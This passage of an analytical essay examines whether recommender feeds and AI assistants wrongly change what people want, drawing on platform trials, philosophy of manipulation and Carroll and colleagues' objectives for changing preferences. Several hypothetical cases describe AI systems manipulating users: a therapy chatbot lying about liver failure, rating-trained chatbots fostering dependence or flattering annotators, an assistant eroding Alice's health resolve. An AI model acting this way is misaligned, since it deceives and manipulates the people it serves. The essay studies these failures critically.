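Russell argued that feeds make people more predictable because predictable people click more. The trials support one step in his argument, since they show that a feed can change at least some opinions and feelings. They offer much less support for the idea that these changes lead to more clicks.

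Piccardi and colleagues come closest to testing whether changing users' attitudes increases engagement. Their extension made people colder or warmer towards the other party, but it had no significant effect on how often they visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reshared posts. The researchers think any effect they missed was probably small. They also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A feed trained on engagement could therefore show people a lot of politics, including hostile posts, and any resulting polarisation would be a side effect. But Russell's argument is about long-term clicking, and one week may be too short for a colder user to become more profitable.

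In the X study, turning the algorithm on both increased engagement and changed opinions, which seems more favourable to Russell, but the new opinions may not have contributed to the engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes, on average, as those in the chronological one, so people may have used X more simply because the posts were more popular. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same posts to people whose opinions had changed and people whose opinions had not, and see which group clicked more.

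The direction of the change also fits poorly with Russell's argument. If people at both extremes are more predictable than people in the middle, a feed that profits from predictability should push left-wing users to the left as well as right-wing users to the right. But on X, Democrats barely moved and polarisation did not rise. Gauthier and colleagues note that effects like these depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, so the conservative tilt may not have come from the pursuit of clicks. They also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so the tilt is not simply his doing.

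Evidence from YouTube also gives little sign that its system pushes users towards extremes. Liu and colleagues analysed the transcripts of recommended videos and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. They also describe an experiment in which bots copied the viewing histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the bots' extremist past, so the system seems to adapt to users' latest choices. Both findings date from after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm, and the transcripts came from non-personalised recommendations.

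None of these trials measured whether users became easier to predict. A platform could test this by randomly assigning new users to a ranked or a chronological feed, then showing both groups the same set of items after a year. If a model predicted the ranked group's clicks more accurately, the first half of Russell's claim would be right. Testing the second half would require comparing a feed trained on the next click alone with an otherwise identical feed trained on clicks over many months. If only the latter feed made people more predictable, the long-term reward would be the likely cause.

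Russell's claim is plausible, but it has no direct support because no one has run such a test. The results from Facebook and YouTube are hard to reconcile with the idea that feeds quickly drive most users to extremes. These trials were too short to detect a slower effect and too coarse to detect one confined to a small minority, so either could still be real.

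## When is it wrong to change what someone wants?

Teachers, friends and novels change what people want, and people are often glad of it. A girl who finds poetry dull may leave school loving it, and a widower may take up sailing because a friend kept inviting him. Nobody has wronged either of them. So if a feed or a chatbot wrongs someone when it changes her preferences, something other than the change itself must make it wrong.

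### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists argued about created wants long before algorithmic feeds existed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958, revised 1998), John Kenneth Galbraith started from diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. People also tend to buy what they need most first. He reasoned that producing more should therefore matter less as a country grows richer. Other economists resisted this conclusion, partly by refusing to compare one person's satisfactions at different times. They said that a man who once wanted a dry roof and now wants cable television has changed, and that there is no common standard for comparing the two wants.

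Galbraith replied that the case for producing more fails anyway if production creates the wants that it satisfies. This happens passively when people see what their neighbours own, and actively through advertising, which cost about $110 billion in 1987. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons just afflict him, we should applaud his efforts to find the shirts. But if he raised the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith thought there could be an admirable case for satisfying even frivolous or immoral wants, as long as satisfying them does not create them.

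Suppose a man has ten wants and can satisfy eight. Firms then offer five new products, persuade him to want them all, and sell him all five. He now has fifteen wants and satisfies thirteen, but he still goes without two things. Galbraith concluded that people may be no better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one. That follows if well-being depends on how much people go without, but if each satisfied want makes a life richer, the man has gained from the five new products.

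In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Friedrich Hayek agreed with Galbraith that most wants are learned but denied that this makes them unimportant. He wrote that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody wanted literature before somebody produced it. His own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and schools teach such tastes on purpose, sometimes with the help of writers. If learned wants were unimportant, he argued, almost everything that people value in culture would be unimportant too.

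Hayek was right about this, and his argument refutes the simplest complaint against a feed, that its users would never have wanted what it shows them by themselves. But a narrower version of Galbraith's argument still holds. A platform that gave people a taste for its videos cannot cite their viewing as independent evidence that the videos are good for them. A literature teacher would be in the same position if her only argument for Austen was that her pupils now asked for more. She can usually give another reason, such as that the novels have made them better at understanding other people.

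Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because rivals compete for the same customers and because other people's example influences each customer more than any one firm does. Both protections are weaker on a feed. Video makers compete with each other, but a single company's ranking determines which of their videos a user sees. It also determines which of her friends' posts she sees, and so whose example reaches her. Still, she can close the app, and the trials on Facebook and X found effects much too small to count as determining anyone's wants.

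### Getting around someone's reasoning

Whether it is wrong to change what someone wants may depend on the method. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), but they disagree about how to define it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The manipulator affects what a person believes, feels or wants in a way she doesn't notice and could not easily notice.

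Susser and colleagues compare two evenings to show when influence is manipulation. On one evening, a woman who loves martinis but should not drink has friends who put fine martinis in front of her to tempt her. She can see what they are doing, so they have not manipulated her even if she gives in. On another, different friends hear that she plans to spend the evening drinking and quietly post articles about calories in alcohol where they know she will see them. She decides not to drink, and agrees that this is the better choice. Susser and colleagues hold that these friends did manipulate her, because she believed the decision was her own when it was partly theirs.

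Susser and colleagues' account of hidden influence explains much of the unease about feeds, since users see the videos but not why the software picked them. The account doesn't require people to understand every psychological mechanism that affects them. Most smokers, for example, can tell roughly why a cigarette packet carries a gruesome photograph. But if the alcohol industry had paid officials to put the photograph there, hoping smokers would take up drinking instead, Susser and colleagues would call the influence hidden.

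Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are a problem for this account because most people would call them manipulative even though they happen in plain view. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who sees through a guilt trip but gives in anyway either had no real choice, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason. Robert Noggle's account covers more of these cases. In a 1996 paper, he argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A guilt trip makes someone feel guiltier than she should, whether or not she notices. In a 2025 version, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle says that manipulators induce mistakes, including acting against one's better judgement. That would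 also cover nagging and the paraded martinis.

Ordinary tastes are the hardest cases for any theory of when it is wrong to change what someone wants, because people seldom acquire them by reasoning. A listener comes to love jazz by hearing a lot of it. If it were wrong to influence people without giving them reasons, it would be wrong for a friend to keep playing her John Coltrane records, or for an applicant to dress up for a job interview.

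A more plausible view is that an influence is wrong when it makes someone's reasoning worse. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons she has. The friend with the records doesn't do this, because hearing jazz puts the listener in a better position to judge whether she likes it. But a theory like Renzo's needs an account of which reasons count, and that is difficult to give for matters of taste. A false report about a school closure could clearly interfere with someone's reasoning, but it is much less clear what reasons she has to prefer cooking videos to political ones.

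The fact that every feed influences tastes to some degree does not justify choosing a particular feed for the influence it has. A company might argue that it does, since every feed has to put something first and some non-rational influence is therefore unavoidable. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how options appear that steer people's choices, make a similar argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds with the example of a man on a packed subway train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. On his way to a job interview, he notices a rival for the job standing by the door and bumps the rival out onto the platform just as the door closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse bumping the rival off the train.

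### Would the person endorse the change?

Another test, drawn from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), is whether the person wants to have the new desire. People have desires about their own desires, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. One addict may hate craving a drug, while another is happy to crave it. Frankfurt thought that the first addict's craving moves him against his will, because he wants to act on a different desire. By extension, a feed would wrong a user if it gave her a desire she would rather not have, such as an urge to check her phone at three in the morning.

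Frankfurt's distinction explains why one person can enjoy an hour of videos while another feels defeated by the same hour. It also explains why the pupil thanks her teacher, since she is glad to be someone who loves poetry. Franklin and colleagues apply it to people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. Helping them lose those instincts would change their preferences in a direction they already endorse.

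The test fails when the influence also changes the higher-order desires. A new member of a sect may want to obey its leader and be proud of wanting to. If his endorsement determines whether he was wronged, the recruiter does less wrong by changing him more thoroughly. Frankfurt accepted something close to this, holding that how someone came to identify with a desire makes no difference to his freedom or responsibility. But Frankfurt was writing about whether people act freely, and the member could be responsible for what he now does even though the recruiter wronged him.

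John Christman therefore looked at how the desire arose. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argued that a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The sect member might say that he approves of how he joined. Christman anticipated this and required that nothing impair the person's ability to reflect when she makes that judgement. A recruit who is kept isolated and short of sleep fails this requirement, but one who has simply been taught to admire the recruiter's methods may meet it. To settle the second case, we would again have to decide which influences damage someone's reasoning.

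Christman's test can also be too strict. Suppose a mother forces her daughter to practise the piano for ten years. The daughter fights every lesson, grows up to love music and still resents having been forced. The 1991 test implies that her love of music is not her own, which seems wrong, since it may be the most important thing in her life. In later work Christman asked whether a person would feel alienated from the desire when she reflected on its history. The pianist would pass that test, though her mother may still have wronged her. Whether a desire is someone's own is therefore a separate question from whether somebody wronged her in producing it.

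Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn, who similarly argues that covert influence undermines autonomy because it leaves people with preferences they cannot correctly explain. Learning and deliberately working on one's own character both pass his test. A platform could apply a similar test by telling people how it had shaped their feeds. Suppose it told a user, "We tried forty kinds of headline on you, and the angry ones kept you here longest." If she then wanted to lose her interest in politics, that would be good evidence that the feed had wronged her, though the evidence would be weaker if she was annoyed but kept the interest. Franklin and colleagues call such desires about one's own desires meta-preferences. These can also change over time, so her reaction might depend on when the platform told her.

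### Who benefits?

People are usually more suspicious of a salesman than of a friend, even when both recommend the same thing. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Susser and colleagues cite, argues that online influence should worry us when the influencer's interests diverge from the user's. Franklin and colleagues make a similar point using Richard Thaler's word "sludge" for techniques that serve their designers instead of the people they affect. The suspicion is reasonable because a company that earns money from attention has less reason to notice or care when a new taste is bad for the person who has it.

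But people often profit from tastes they have helped to form without doing anything wrong. A piano teacher earns more if her pupils come to love music, and booksellers hold readings in the hope of creating customers. Conversely, someone can manipulate another person entirely for that person's good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may well have done the right thing overall. Yet an honest way of helping would have been better, which suggests that something was wrong with the manipulation even though it served the woman's interest. Renzo's explanation is that the friend decided for her that she would achieve her goal, when she should have been free to choose whether to pursue it.

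Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Manipulation can trap people in abusive relationships, cost them money or weaken democratic institutions, and it seems worse the more harm it does. But a change in what someone wants can be harmful without wronging anyone. A novel about refugees might leave a comfortable reader sleeping badly and giving away money she used to spend on holidays. The novelist hasn't wronged her, even though she may be worse off by many ordinary measures.

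Changing what someone wants can also be wrong when it does no measurable harm. Suppose a husband discourages his wife for years, in small ways she never quite notices, until she no longer wants the career she had planned. She might be as content as she would have been with the career, and a survey of her satisfaction would show no loss. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, he may even have improved hers, because what she wants is now easier to get.

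### Sour grapes and injustice

The wife's new contentment is a typical adaptive preference. Jon Elster gave the idea its modern form in *Sour Grapes* (1983), where he asked why a theory of justice should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what is available. He distinguished this shrinking, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberate efforts to change one's own character. The fox who decides that the grapes are sour is fooling himself, unlike a man who cannot afford to travel and sets out to enjoy gardening. Elster thought one sign of sour grapes is that the old desire tends to come back when the person becomes able to satisfy it.

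Martha Nussbaum used the idea to criticise policies based on people's existing preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation, but afterwards they began to demand better. Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, including health and bodily safety, whether or not people have learned to want them.

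This is risky because outsiders may treat poor women's preferences as defective and overrule them. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argued that many such preferences are sensible responses to bad options. A woman who gives her husband the best food may believe he deserves it. She may also be keeping the peace in a marriage she cannot afford to leave, in which case she needs an income more than new values. Khader limited the criticism to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions hostile to it, and that she would probably revise if her conditions improved and she thought the matter over. Even then, Khader wanted outsiders to decide with the people concerned what to change.

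A system that adapted perfectly to its users would serve adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options, as well as any others. Suppose a job site shows a school-leaver mostly nursing and secretarial posts because girls with similar records clicked on those. She has never thought of engineering, so she clicks on them too, and the site treats her clicks as evidence that the posts suit her. The site has helped to keep an unfair pattern in place without changing what she wants.

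If the site added engineering jobs and said why, it might change what she wants. But she could see the new options and ignore them, so it would be hard to call this manipulation. If it secretly tested which messages made girls feel ashamed of wanting to be nurses, it might change her preferences faster, but it would be doing roughly what the husband did to his wife. The argument from adaptive preferences therefore supports giving people more options and better information much more than it supports secretly changing what they want, even towards something fairer.

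### Four cases

The proposed tests give different answers for a teacher, an advertisement, a therapy chatbot and a feed.

| Case | Does it damage reasoning? | Would the person endorse the change and how it came about? | Whose interest does it serve? | Does it harm her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher reads novels aloud until a pupil loves them | No | Probably, in time | Mostly the pupil's | Unlikely |
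| An advertiser targets a teenager when she feels worthless | Yes | Unlikely, if she knew | The advertiser's | Probably |
| A therapy chatbot lies to a client to put her off drinking | Yes | The change, yes; the lie, perhaps not | The client's | Probably not |
| A feed narrows a user's tastes by accident | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly the company's | It depends what she loses |

The teacher's case is easy to judge as long as she is honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers and makes the student better at examining her own views. The student ends up with more control over her life, but the teacher still took away a decision that an honest conversation might have left to her. Only the test of reasoning detects this, because the student may be grateful and the class did her good.

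The tests give the same result for the advertisement. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers as young as 14 felt stressed, useless or like a failure. The newspaper said advertisers could use this to reach them at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the research was only meant to show marketers how people express themselves. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that the practice is manipulative, but they leave open whether Facebook engaged in it. An advertisement that lists a product's price and ingredients is very different, although a firm can also mislead people by its choice of facts.

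Some philosophers doubt that advertising has much power over people. In 1997, Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that its critics vastly overestimate its influence. If he was right, advertising does less harm, but an advertiser who tries to exploit a miserable 14-year-old and fails has still done something wrong. Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

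Therapy is unusual because clients often ask for help changing their own preferences. Suppose a client tells a chatbot that she wants to stop wanting a drink every evening. If the chatbot teaches her exercises and explains how they work, it passes all the tests. If it falsely tells her that her symptoms point to liver failure, it is still pursuing the change she asked for, and she may be healthier as a result. But she has lost the chance to decide based on true information, and if she finds out, she may not believe the next warning.

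A harder case arises when the chatbot is trained on users' ratings. Suppose it stops her drinking by honest means but also learns to say whatever brings her back every night, until she would rather talk to it than see her friends. It need not lie to her, and she gives it top ratings and is glad of its company. Her new desire passes the endorsement test unless she learns why the chatbot's replies are so hard to leave. To see the problem, we have to ask whose interest the desire serves and what she loses by it. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, and that seems right here. People accept that a café owner wants them to come back every day, but a therapist is supposed to help them manage without one.

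The feed in the last row resembles the myopic one in Dean and Morgenstern's model, which gradually weakened a user's interest in politics by showing her the cooking videos she liked best. It showed her nothing false and put no pressure on her. The influence was hidden from her, but also from the company.

### Does manipulation require intent?

Susser and colleagues say that manipulation requires intent. People feel like puppets when they discover that somebody was secretly steering them, but not when they learn that the weather or the layout of a street affected them without their noticing. On this view, a feed that changes what its user wants without anyone intending it may be bad for her, but it has not manipulated her.

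Other philosophers think that people can manipulate without meaning to. In an example from Kate Manne, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how you get them to do it. Michael Klenk requires even less, defining a manipulator as someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons.

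Klenk's account applies easily to software, which cares about nothing, but it may count too many things as manipulation. A radio station that plays the most popular songs is not trying to give listeners reasons to like them, yet it would be odd to say that the station manipulates everyone who comes to like one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever produce more of some behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. It could easily settle on tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The algorithm keeps a trick because of its effect on people, just as a human manipulator does. So I think it is fair to call the algorithm manipulative even though nobody intended the result, but misleading to use the word for the accidental feed, which changed its user's tastes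 only as a side effect.

The owners of either kind of system may learn more about its effects after launch. Suppose a company launches a feed in January with no idea that it affects what users care about. In June the company learns from a trial that the feed is making users lose interest in their friends, and in July it leaves the feed running because it is profitable. The software is the same, but the managers are now knowingly accepting the effect. By Baron's standard they are manipulating their users from July, if not before. If they could have run the trial in January and chose not to, they were at least careless.

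Whether the word "manipulation" applies matters more for blaming the managers than for helping the users. In *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi set intentions aside and ask whether a recommender makes anyone worse off or violates anyone's rights. They also say that exposing people to a risk of harm can be wrong in itself. A doctor who treats a patient negligently wrongs her even if she recovers. By the same reasoning, a company could wrong its users by releasing a feed without checking how it affects them, even if it turns out to have no effect.

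## Should the earlier or the later preferences judge the change?

Whether someone approves of a change in what she wants can depend on when we ask her. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and order her fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but obeying would make her first instruction pointless, since she gave it for just such an occasion.

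In that version, Alice changed her mind without the assistant's help. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to eat well, so it soothes them. She goes back to eating badly and is content. The earlier Alice would have been horrified and might have called this manipulation, but the later Alice approves of it.

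If the assistant lied about the risks, we can object to the lie without choosing between the earlier and the later Alice's preferences. But it may have told her only true and comforting things, such as how many people with her condition live to be eighty. The earlier Alice could then complain that the assistant wore down her resolve, and the later Alice could reply that it freed her from needless worry.

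### Past, present and future selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether people have reason to satisfy desires they no longer have. People want some desires satisfied only if they still have them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim this evening, for example, usually wants to swim only if she still feels like it by then, so she loses nothing by not going if she has lost interest. Alice, however, expected to want fast food and wanted the assistant to refuse it anyway, so the fact that she wants it now does not by itself cancel her instruction.

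Later preferences have a claim too, because people sometimes cannot know in advance what a change will be like. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. Becoming a parent is the usual example. A woman without children can't tell how much she would value life with a child, and once she has one, she judges by values that parenthood has changed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, take Paul's work as a reason not to anchor people to their current values, since that could keep them from having such experiences.

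Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a rational choice should depend on a weighted combination of what the person valued in the past, values now and expects to value later.

We can apply this to Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Let w be the weight on Bob as he is now and 1 − w the weight on whoever he becomes. If the system leaves him alone, he stays the same and scores each step at 10. If it converts him, his present self scores each step at −100 and his later self scores it at +100, which gives a weighted score of 100 − 200w. Converting him therefore scores higher than leaving him alone whenever w is below 0.45.

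So the answer depends on the weights, and it is hard to say where they should come from. It also depends on how strongly the later Bob feels. If conversion made him score conspiracy theories at +1,000, his present self would need more than 90% of the weight to prevent the conversion. Pettigrew writes about how people should make their own decisions. A platform that used his rule would be deciding for a user, and it could profit from turning that user into one later self instead of another.

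### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. They use the DR-MDP, their model of a person whose reward function can change, to compare eight objectives a designer might choose in such a situation. Let r(θ, t) be the score the person would give to what happens at step t if she were in cognitive state θ. She starts in θ₀, is in θₜ at step t and ends in θ_H. Let pₜ(θ) be the chance that she would have been in θ at step t if the system had done nothing. Let V(θ, π) be the total score she would expect from policy π if she judged every step from θ.

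| Objective | Formula | Idea | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Permits any influence that wins the person over by the end |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | If later preferences do not count, there is no reason to change them | Can lock in the first preferences or push the person away from them |
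| Natural shifts | Σ pₜ(θ) r(θ, t), over every θ and t | The preferences she would have had without the system should judge | Cannot aim to improve on those preferences, and may still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | Pleasing people at each moment is safe once influence is off the table | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
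| Myopic | r(θₜ, t), for the present step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t), for one chosen θ* | One set of preferences is the right one | Somebody has to choose θ*, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, inaction) for every θ, and no other such policy is better for one θ and worse for none | Nobody she could become should be worse off because the system exists | Often only inaction qualifies |

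Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for each objective in several small examples. Besides Bob, these include a reader who loses trust in her feed once it shows her clickbait, and Diana, the tired woman with an AI personal trainer. A fourth example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it.

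| Objective | Bob | Derek | The reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge her |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop | News | Nudge her |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
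| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait, then news once she has lost trust | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |

The table leaves out the privileged objective because its policy depends on which preferences the designer picks. Every other objective gives the same result for Bob and Diana because their scores are identical. None of these objectives can satisfy someone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but get Diana off the couch. Not everyone will think that, since Diana may have a good reason to stay there.

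A designer could decide by hand to give priority to the preferences of the original Bob and the energetic Diana. That is manageable for two people in two situations, but a feed influences its users' hobbies, holidays and politics, and somebody would have to decide which preferences should count in each case. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 to use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find this out, because nobody can put a user into that state and ask her.

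### Freezing the first preferences

Judging a system only by a person's first preferences means it gains nothing by changing them to win approval later, but it may also keep the person from reconsidering them. Developers use something close to this standard when they learn a model of what someone wants and then train a system to score as highly as possible on that model over a long period. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

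If Bob is instead already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him back, against his new wishes. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories in each new survey.

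A system may even prevent people from discovering what else they might like. In the cooking game where a player comes to enjoy whatever job she does, suppose she at first enjoys only handling plates, and wanders to the far side of the kitchen, where there are onions. Carrying one back would take almost no extra effort and would help the team. But she would also come to like handling onions a little, and might then deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximised her initial preferences would block her way to the onions, even if using them would have raised the score.

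Tomašev and colleagues show how a milder kind of lock-in could arise with an assistant that keeps learning but lags behind its user. In their model, the assistant has a picture of her values and at each step moves it a fraction λ of the way towards what she values now. Its influence meanwhile pulls her a fraction α of the way back towards that picture. Her experience of the world pulls her a fraction w of the way towards the values that would best suit her circumstances. Suppose those circumstances change at a steady speed v. If we leave out the influence of friends and chance, the model's equations imply that her values trail behind by

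(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v = 1 and w = 0.1, she trails by 10 units if the assistant has no influence on her, and by 50 if α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05. A faster-learning assistant with λ = 0.5 would reduce the 50 to 14. In the model, people rely on an assistant according to how well it matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. So a user can keep trusting her assistant while both fall behind her circumstances.

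The model assumes that some set of values best suits any given circumstances, and that an assistant pulls people towards its picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that fitting in is ethically right, and they note that resisting some social processes may be morally necessary. An out-of-date picture of the user and some influence over them are enough to produce the result, even if nobody wants to freeze the user's values.

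Maximising someone's first preferences can also change them, as Derek's case shows. The ambitious Derek gives a high score to every step he spends as a poet, so a system that counts only those scores will encourage him to write and never stop. Writing turns him into someone who hates being a poet and scores each further step at −10, but the system doesn't count these later scores.

Similarly, the trusting reader scores clickbait above news, so a system that judges by her first preferences will show her clickbait forever, even after she has lost interest in it.

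The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the standard change as the person would have changed without the system. If Charlie would have questioned his way of thinking after a year, the chatbot should start using his new preferences then. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system, so it still makes him a miserable poet. The objective also does little to help someone who would not have improved unaided. If Charlie would never have questioned his way of thinking, his unhealthy preferences would remain the standard throughout his therapy.

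### Letting the last preferences decide

People often judge better in hindsight. A pupil who has learned to love poetry can compare life with it to life without it, which she couldn't do when she still found it dull. If judging the change by her earlier preferences would hold her back, it may seem natural to wait and use her later ones.

But when the system can affect her answer, any successful influence also produces someone who approves of it. Under the real-time objective, Bob's horror at the first conspiracy theory at least subtracts 100 points, which the system has to make up later. Under the final objective, his horror does not count, so converting him is the best policy even if the system has only one step.

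Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots comes close to this objective, because annotators compare replies after reading them. A reply can earn a good rating by flattering the annotator, sounding authoritative or leaving out information that would have changed her mind.

The final objective also creates an incentive to manipulate the moment of judgement. In Derek's case, the highest-scoring policy keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He gives up poetry, regains his old ambition and looks back with satisfaction on his years as a poet, although he hated them at the time. A platform could do much the same by surveying its users just after a pleasant week.

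A later judgement deserves more trust if the person has learned something relevant since the earlier one. If Alice's doctor has told her that the original diagnosis was wrong, the assistant should order her the food. If she is just hungry and tired, it has much less reason to think she now knows better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws this distinction between "legitimate" changes in moral preference, which an AI system should follow, and "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. The paper also shows how hard they are to tell apart. If someone's answers to moral questions drift over time, she may have stopped weighing all the information, or worked out what she really thinks. A developer who sees only the answers does not know whether to follow the drift or treat it as noise.

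### Requiring every self to agree

If neither the earlier nor the later preferences can be trusted to judge alone, a designer could require both to agree, along with every other set of preferences the person might come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it is no worse than inaction under any of these sets of preferences. Both Alices, for example, might prefer an assistant that finds healthy food they enjoy to no assistant, even though they disagree about burgers. Of the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD discards any for which another passing policy is better under at least one set of preferences and worse under none.

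This is less trivial than the case of Bob suggests, because requiring agreement sometimes still permits influence. In another example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to choose either career, and Taylor will come to prefer whichever one it picks. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that remaining undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to recommend either career and forbids it to do nothing.

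Requiring agreement also rules out an odd consequence of the real-time objective. Suppose some influence makes a person enjoy everything more, although she would rather be without it whether or not she is under its effect:

| | System influences her | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In her original state | 0 | 5 |
| In her changed state | 20 | 25 |

Doing nothing returns her to her original state by the next step. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points. Influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so a system that maximises real-time reward will do that, even though she objects in both states. Someone who thinks only enjoyment matters might accept the result. Carroll and colleagues would rather respect her wishes, since her wishes about this never change.

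Requiring agreement is a problem because it gives a veto to every set of preferences the person could have. The original Bob vetoes conspiracy theories and the tired Diana vetoes nudges. If a reading app could lead a pupil to either love or hate poetry, the version of her who hates it might veto the lessons that would have led her to love it. Adding an ideally wise version of the pupil would not help, because it would only add another veto.

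*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, objects that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, but reply that if no action would be good from every point of view, developers may want to reconsider building the system at all. That reply is reasonable for a new product that might turn people into conspiracy theorists. It is less convincing for Diana, who stays on the couch because her tired self has a veto, or for a school, which could hardly teach anything if it needed the consent of every adult a child might become.

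Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective can settle what is best for someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of what is best. For instance, a friend who is unsure whether to encourage Derek to become a poet might ask him whether he would want to be one if it meant coming to hate it.

### Preferences about preferences

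The friend's question is about what Derek wants to want. According to *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, Russell raised a related puzzle in the book by asking whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to start preferring B. If she judges only by her present preference for A, the answer seems to be no. Yet people often try to do this. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one of its two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine.

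Users' meta-preferences, or desires about their own desires, could help to decide between their earlier and later preferences. Frankfurt used such desires to explain free will. Ashton and Franklin argue that no one can separate welcome changes from manipulative ones without knowing the user's meta-preferences. They criticise earlier proposals that try to prevent or penalise changes based only on their cause, because some users are glad that a recommender changed them.

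Ashton and Franklin distinguish several things that a system might ask about:

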